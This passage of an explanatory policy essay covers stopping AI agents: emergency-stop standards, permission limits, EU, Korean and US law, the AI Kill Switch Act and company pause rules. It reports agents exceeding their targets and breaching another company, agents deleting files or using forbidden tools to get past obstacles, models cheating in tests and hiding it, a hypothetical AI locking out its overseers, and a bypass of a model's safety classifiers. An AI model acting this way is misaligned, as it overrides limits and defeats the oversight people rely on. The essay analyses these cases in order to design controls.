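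That diagnosis mainly supports tighter constraints, since a rule confining the agents to the intended targets would probably have blocked all 19 actions. But no such rule was in place when the runs began, and after that only a stop could have helped. The rate of about 8% of runs comes from a test in which the agents' task was to hack, so it isn't an estimate for agents that do office work.

A series of permitted actions can also do harm even if no single action would. OpenAI has told US standards officials that incidents might result from the order and combination of an agent's tool calls. A company can write rules about combinations, such as forbidding an agent to email anyone outside the company after it has opened customer records. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of tools, so nobody will think of them all.

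### Limits before switches

Engineers have long treated a machine's emergency stop as secondary to other protection. ISO 13850 calls it "a complementary protective measure" and forbids using it as a substitute for safeguards such as guards over moving parts. ISO's 1996 edition described it as a backup, for example in case of failure. The standard doesn't apply to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and an AI agent that can destroy a database in nine seconds arguably belongs in that group.

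Although the emergency stop has a secondary role, ISO requires it to be available at all times and to override all the machine's other functions, without impairing protective ones such as the release of trapped people. Designers must also make it safe enough that nobody has to think about the consequences before pressing it. This requirement is difficult to meet for an agent that could leave employees unpaid when it stops.

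An agent will probably need its backup more often than a machine does, because an engineer can at least list the moving parts of a saw and put a guard over each one.

A conference on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 also treated the ability to stop an agent as one requirement among several. Its companion report on agents drew on developers' published practices, research and government guidance to set out ten principles:

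| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege, traceable identity, auditability |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility, human oversight |

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its current task needs. Interruptibility means that people can override the agent at any point and that the agent can't tamper with the override. The principles are ordered by stage in a system's life, not by importance. Still, the contributors found the strongest agreement at the design stage, and they said that one purpose of giving an agent an identity is to support intervention. Their work is good evidence of what developers and governments recommend, but it doesn't measure how much harm each principle prevents.

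The Stanford article argues that Berkeley's profile relies too heavily on shutdown as a single event. If an agent has passed tasks and keys to other agents, "killing the parent does not recall the children". The article proposes adding other controls around the kill switch. A filter blocks actions outside the approved list, and a dry run compares the agent's planned actions with its permissions. Caps on frequency, spending and scope ideally take effect early enough that nobody needs the switch. After a stop, another control isolates the agent and reverses its changes.

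This arrangement is sensible, but the article presents no tests of it, and the controls come from the author's own catalogue of 48. The article also disagrees with Berkeley less than its title suggests. Berkeley's profile already recommends least privilege and treats agents as untrusted, and the article praises it for both. The article adds that permissions fixed at deployment don't suit an agent that chooses tools and delegates tasks as it works, so software has to check each action when the agent attempts it.

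Security practitioners have become more worried about agents with too much access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's August 2026 list of risks. The ranking depends heavily on practitioners' judgement. Prompt injection, which ranks first, would not have made the top ten if OWASP had counted incidents alone.

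Companies that sell identity and access software tend to favour limits most strongly. Kontsevoy calls relying on a kill switch "a fundamental mistake", arguing that a properly governed agent never receives a task outside policy, so "there is nothing to kill". He proposes that trusted software check each task's purpose, resource, context and applicable policies, and refuse any action outside those policies.

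The security company Check Point takes a more moderate position, according to *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* ("An AI agent's kill switch is only the last resort"), an article in the Finnish electronics magazine ETN. Check Point accepts that every agent needs a kill switch, and wants an immediate, automatic stop when an attacker has taken control of one. It believes a much more common problem is an agent that deletes files or uses a forbidden tool to get past an obstacle to completing its task. For this it recommends steering, in which software compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and offers the agent a safe alternative.

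In Check Point's own experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents finished their tasks nearly as often as they did with no protection. These were research trials and did not test a product on sale. The company also warns that users will look for ways around security software that interrupts work too readily, which is a good reason not to use a kill switch for small mistakes.

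All these companies have a commercial interest in the question. Teleport sells access control, so its chief executive has an interest in describing the danger as excessive privileges. CrowdStrike sells a kill switch and has the opposite interest, though its product also relies on limits, such as the block on relaunching. When the product went on sale, it could stop an agent only at a gateway, and termination on the computer itself was planned for later.

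PocketOS is good evidence for Kontsevoy's view that people often can't react in time, but it doesn't show that a switch is unnecessary. The kettle refunds would pass every test he proposes, because nothing in the software's data showed a problem with the purpose, the resource, the context or the policy. His argument works for harm that the people who wrote the policy foresaw.

Perez's account of stopping helps explain why an override doesn't compete with identity and constraint controls. Perez calls stopping "at once narrower and broader" than human oversight. It is narrower because a stop is a fail-safe for when ordinary safeguards have failed rather than continuous supervision, and broader because it need not involve a person, as when a spending limit ends an agent's session at three in the morning. Perez also wants permissions that restrict a system before anyone has to stop it, but points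 out that none of OWASP's preventive remedies halts a system already running.

A shop that can set up only one control at first should therefore usually start with limits, at least where it can predict the main dangers. In the faulty shift, if a shop with both controls removed its override, wrong refunds would rise from about 256 to 960. If it removed its limits instead, they would rise to about 2,560.

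## Who may order a halt, and on what evidence?

The online shop decides who may stop its returns agent, because it runs the agent and bears the losses. The decision is harder when a government official, or an employee of a company that the agent is harming, wants a halt but someone else controls the system.

An engineer has the technical capacity to stop a system if she can end the orchestrator or revoke the credentials. Authority is the right or duty to use that capacity, and it comes from a law, a contract or a company's own rules. Capacity and authority often belong to different people. A cloud company's engineer can shut down a customer's agent but may have no right to do so, while a regulator may have the right but no access to the servers. Perez adds that a rule about stopping has to settle what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

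### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

All of these points were in dispute in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released the same model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable 5, programs called classifiers detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and diverted them to a weaker model. The case for releasing Fable 5 to everyone depended on those classifiers.

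On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, saying it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The government's stated reason was that someone had shown a way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic, officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5 and got it to identify security flaws and show how to exploit them. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding.

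Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Both positions have some merit. If the classifiers were the main difference between Fable 5 and a model too dangerous to release widely, a working bypass was a good reason to act before anyone used it. But if people could get the same help from other public models, withdrawing these two gave little protection. Outsiders can't settle the question, because the government has published neither the directive nor its legal basis.

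The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, after training a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. The restart therefore depended on evidence that the company had fixed the specific fault. Perez notes that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect such evidence.

The case showed that the US government can take a leading model offline within hours, but it did not establish what standard the government must meet to do so. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the country has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a national-security asset but no coherent legal framework for using that power. The same month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest at the government's request, even though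 the request rested only on voluntary agreements.

### What the law requires

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider, which supplies the system, must build this in, and the deployer, which uses the system, assigns the person who may press the button. Under Article 26(5), the deployer must also suspend use when it has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

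Neither article gives a public authority power over the stop button. National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, but they may give it up to fifteen working days to comply. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers concern whether a product stays on the market, and they would be slow against an agent that is already doing harm.

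According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028.

South Korea has a provision that works more like an emergency power. Article 60 of its 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". They must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use a switch it never had to install. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the central government, with no dedicated institution behind it, could work in a real emergency.

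The United States has no equivalent rule in force. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which calls in item MANAGE 2.4 for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems to be "in place and applied". California's legislature passed a binding rule in SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model's training, the model itself and every derivative under their control. They would also have had to state in advance when they would use a shutdown, and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

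| Provision | Who may stop the system or order a stop | What justifies it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person the deployer assigns to oversee it | That person's judgement | Binding, but postponed |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer | "Reason to consider" that it presents a risk | Binding, but postponed |
| Korea, Article 60 | The head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Binding unless there is good cause to refuse |
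| NIST, MANAGE 2.4 | Whoever the organisation makes responsible | Results inconsistent with the intended use | Voluntary |
| California, SB 1047 | The developer | Conditions the developer sets in advance | Vetoed |

### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez examined forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Of these, the EU and Vietnamese laws and the older Korean act provide a way to stop a running system. The other four suspend a service or end someone's right to use it.

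Some of these requirements are far from an emergency stop. Under California's act, if a customer alters a licensed system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for every other customer.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility most clearly. The duty to act after a serious incident falls first on developers and providers, who must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension or recall without waiting for the company to act.

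Seven in forty makes such requirements look slightly rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, which all address the same problem, and none requires the company to end a conversation. Counting those thirteen as one raises the share from 17.5% to 25%. Perez also left out laws for particular industries. Under a Texas statute, for example, a state department must suspend or restrict the authorisation of a self-driving vehicle that is not in safe condition, so a robotaxi may be easier to stop by law than an office agent.

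According to Perez, none of the seven gives a complete account of how several companies should coordinate a stop, what records they must preserve or when the system may run again. None of the instruments in force covers the chips that models run on. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. It recommends controls and audits but doesn't mention halting a system.

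### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the US House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would fill part of this gap. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Perez describes it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

Lieu's 13 July draft of the bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It also covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

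A covered company would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Like SB 1047, the bill considers the risk that a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure.

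The government could order a company to act after a "covered incident". The draft lists four kinds, and all of them exclude events in structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
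- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

An order would go through these steps:

1. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the incident.
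3. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and operating records, notifies users where practicable and confirms that it has complied.
4. The department verifies this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data, and the secretary reports to Congress.
5. The company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails.
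6. The company can ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days of receiving it.

The bill would not give officials direct access to a developer's servers, according to Anadolu Agency, so the company would remain responsible for carrying out the halt. The draft also does not say what the company would have to prove before an order ends, although the return of Fable 5 three weeks earlier had depended on such proof.

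Breaking the general requirements could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. One day's fine at the higher rate equals about 15 days' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from its system, but about three and a half hours' revenue for one that earns $50 billion. The largest developers might defy an order despite the fine, but the department could also ask the attorney general to take them to court.

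In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, after which its sponsors would have to introduce it again. He gained some influence when House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, lists at least eleven cosponsors from both parties as of 5 October. In MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, the Republican representative Brett Guthrie also supports requiring a kill switch.

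### Would the bill have covered the cases behind it?

The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face breach and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, for which the government "had to awkwardly use an export law". The draft's wording makes both claims doubtful.

The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test, and the draft law excludes incidents in structured testing. Broadband Breakfast raises this problem, and Anadolu Agency concludes that the breach would not necessarily have triggered the law. A government lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they reached another company's computers, but having to win that argument first would delay an official's order to halt.

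The June suspension fits the draft's criteria even less well. Researchers had found a way to misuse Fable 5, but nobody had died, no reported damage came near $100 million, and the model had not concealed anything or pursued a goal of its own. The draft lets the secretary issue an emergency order only after an incident has occurred. A credible risk of an incident is relevant only to the abilities that a company must maintain. The bill would therefore have given the Department of Homeland Security no clear power to do what the Commerce Department did. It also does not stop the Commerce Department from using export law again.

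Other parts of the definition are very broad. An agent that deletes a colleague's files to get past an obstacle is arguably pursuing a goal its operator did not intend, and the draft sets no minimum harm for a loss-of-control scenario. Concealment is covered just as broadly. Perez cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which every leading model tried to cheat and none reliably admitted it. Tests are exempt, but similar behaviour in ordinary use might meet the definition. That leaves the requirement of a proportionate response as the main limit on what the secretary could order.

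### Should a government have this power?

One argument for letting a government order a halt is that a company loses revenue when it stops its own system, while other people may bear much of the harm if it doesn't. Another is that victims usually have no power over the system, as Hugging Face had none over OpenAI's agents. A government may also have intelligence about an attack that the company lacks. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that supports the bill, points out that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their systems.

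Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the opposing case in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The reporting deadline in the draft is a reason to agree with him, since a company has 15 days to report a covered incident and the hacking of Hugging Face was over in five. The secretary could act sooner on information from another source, but the bill doesn't ensure that anyone provides it. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence, which would address this problem more directly than issuing orders faster would.

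A legal power to order a halt also can't replace the technical ability to carry it out. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. Ordering those people to halt the AI would achieve nothing, because they couldn't comply.

Thierer also expects officials to misuse the power. Reason cites an "internet kill switch" proposed in 2010, which failed partly over concerns that government control could threaten speech and create a single point of failure. The power to shut down a service that many people use to find information and to write raises a similar concern. The draft offers some protection by listing the triggers, involving three senior officials, and providing for reports to Congress and review by a court. But the official who issued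 the order also decides the first appeal. If a company appeals at the end of the 48 hours and the secretary takes all five days to reject the appeal, a mistaken order will have lasted a week by then. The court has no deadline for its review.

But the government would still have a kill switch if the bill were voted down. It used one in June under an unpublished directive, with no stated evidence and no appeal that the public could follow. A statute that named the triggers and gave a court a role would be better, but only if it also limited the use of export law to order a halt.

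Thierer warns of a "false baseline of safety," in which companies do what the law demands and nothing more. The draft is open to this criticism because it requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability but not to run regular drills, so a company could comply even if its switch had stopped working. Requiring drills would be better than dropping the shutdown requirement, since some widely used agents have no documented way to stop them.

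The objection about competition is weaker. Thierer thinks such rules could put American developers at a disadvantage, and Reason compares them to the years of approvals that it says held back commercial drones in the United States while China came to dominate the market. But the bill doesn't require approval before a company releases a model, and its thresholds exclude all but the largest developers. Thierer is right that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, which limits what the bill can achieve. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network predicts the opposite effect on competition, that developers who can shut down their agents will win more customers. Neither he nor Thierer has evidence from a law of this kind.

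*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), an article by Kevin Frazier and Lisa Klaassen for the legal website Lawfare, warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who would give the order, because it names one official. It is less clear about what would be shut off. An order would stop a model or cut off its users, but it would not reach a customer's orchestrator that switches to another company's model, or a payment already in a queue. The bill's main weakness is its conditions for an order, which leave out the June case and could include minor misbehaviour.

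### How much evidence is enough?

The evidence needed for a halt should depend on what the halt costs. Suppose p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the harm that a measure would then prevent, and C is the cost of the measure, which people pay whether or not the danger is real. The measure is worth taking if:

p × H > C, or p > C / H

The table applies this to an invented danger that would cause $1 billion of harm.

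| Measure | Cost | Harm it would prevent | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a suspicious group of accounts | $1 million | $200 million | 0.5% |
| Disable one of the model's abilities | $20 million | $800 million | 2.5% |
| Withdraw the model from everyone | $300 million | $1 billion | 30% |

An official who is 10% sure of the danger should disable the ability but not withdraw the model. In this example, withdrawal would not be the best choice even if the danger were certain, because it costs $280 million more than disabling the ability and would prevent only another $200 million of harm. This is the best argument for graduated orders.

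But the narrower measure has to be ready before the emergency. In June, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, and it still had to train the classifier that eventually blocked the bypass. So the practical choice on 12 June was between leaving both models available and withdrawing them from everyone. A rule requiring companies to prepare narrower stops in advance would make acting on weak evidence less disruptive.

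The figures also don't account for uncertainty about H. If the harm could be a pandemic, even a very small probability would justify almost any halt, so whoever estimates H would largely control the decision. That is a good reason to require officials to publish their estimate, or at least show it to a court.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Companies make most decisions to halt without government involvement. Axios reports that at OpenAI, an AI monitor reads AI agents' written reasoning and issues alerts, and staff pause the activity unless they can rule out danger within 30 minutes.

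The word "unless" in OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on the person who wants the work to continue. A more familiar rule would put it on the person who suspects a problem, and the activity would continue until somebody showed that it was dangerous. Because OpenAI's rule calls for a pause when there is doubt, a responder who is unsure, or who can't reach the right engineer in time, doesn't have to justify stopping.

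Suppose a company receives 1,000 alerts, 50 of them real, and its staff can correctly classify 70% of the alerts as real or false within 30 minutes. The rest remain uncertain.

| Rule | Real dangers paused | Harmless activities paused |
|---|---|---|
| Pause only if staff confirm the danger | 35 of 50 | 0 of 950 |
| Pause unless staff confirm a false alarm | 50 of 50 | 285 of 950 |
| Pause at once, then investigate | 50 of 50 | 950 of 950 |

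On these invented figures, OpenAI's default catches 15 more dangers and interrupts 285 harmless activities, or 19 for each extra danger. That trade-off is good for a test of hacking skills but would be bad for an agent that dispatches ambulances. In the hacking test, one missed danger can mean a break-in at another company, while a needless pause delays some researchers by an afternoon.

Pausing immediately stops each real case up to half an hour sooner. It also interrupts all 950 harmless activities, though staff would release 665 of them within 30 minutes. Pausing immediately suits fast agents whose work can safely wait, and OpenAI has stated a similar aim of fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues.

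The default still gives staff half an hour to find a reason to call an alert false, and a team with a deadline may find one too easily. If staff wrongly dismissed five of the 50 real dangers, OpenAI's rule would lead to a pause in only 45 cases. The company could reduce this risk by having someone outside the affected team make the decision and by recording the reason for every dismissal.

### Halting development is a different promise

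In May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. News reports called one of them a kill switch. *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’* (Sloan, 2024) reports that the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The agreement had no legal force and did not define the thresholds.

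Even a company that kept this promise might be unable to stop an agent. It can halt the training of its next model while the current one goes on serving customers, or withdraw the current model and go on training the next. The two decisions also rest on different evidence. A company can take days or weeks to decide whether to halt development, using test results, and few outsiders depend on an unreleased model. It may have only minutes to decide whether to halt a running agent, based on a monitor's alert, while customers are using it.

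The companies' own policies mostly concern development and release. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest risk level until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Google DeepMind would withhold a model from release if the risk were unacceptable. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment "as needed", but only in two of the three competitive situations its policy describes.

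A halt to development can also be partial. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the highest risk level for cybersecurity. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that it had undone some of a model's training in February and frozen part of its training in April. Nobody outside Anthropic could have judged either of its decisions at the time, because the company had not announced them.

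Under the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, the commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill could complement the AI Kill Switch Act, which covers running systems and largely exempts what happens in tests.

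### Is the order genuine?

An agent can mistake a stranger with a copied display name for its owner, and a company's staff can likewise mistake a forged government order for a real one. Suppose an email that appears to come from the Department of Homeland Security gives a developer 90 minutes to withdraw its main model. If the staff obey a forged order, an attacker has shut down the service for every customer without breaking into anything. But ignoring a genuine order would allow the harm that prompted it to continue and lead to fines for the company.

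The AI Kill Switch Act contains no method for checking an order. Korea's law makes checking harder, because the head of any central agency may demand a shutdown and the act doesn't define which agencies count. A workable procedure would name in advance the few offices that can issue orders, give each a digital signature, and have the company confirm an order by calling the office on a number it already has. While it checks, the company could take a small, reversible step, such as slowing the service or refusing new accounts.

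A company has to decide how many people should be able to stop an agent. Suppose each person with this power has a 0.3 probability of noticing a given problem and acting on it, independently of the others, and also stops the agent needlessly once in ten years. The last column applies if the company requires two people to agree.

| People with the power | Chance that at least one acts | Needless stops a year | Chance that at least two act |
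|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1 | 0% |
| 3 | 66% | 0.3 | 22% |
| 10 | 97% | 1 | 85% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 10 | Almost 100% |

Increasing the number of people who can order a halt from one to ten more than triples the chance of a stop. Increasing it further to a hundred adds very little to that chance, but needless stops rise tenfold. Requiring two people to agree protects against a single careless or malicious employee, but if only three people had the authority, most real problems would not lead to a halt.

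People don't act independently, so the table overstates how well large groups do. Everyone who passed the trapped man at Davis station had the power to stop the escalator, and each may have assumed that somebody else would. Giving the power to many people works better if one of them is on duty and knows that the decision is hers.

The right number of people also depends on what the stop does. Stopping an escalator needlessly can injure riders, but anyone may press the button because a delay can kill. By the same reasoning, a company could let any employee pause a single agent's session, but require a duty manager to revoke its credentials and two senior people to shut down every agent at once. A clerk who sees the payroll agent adding a bonus twice could then pause it without asking permission, and the finance director could decide whether it should run again.
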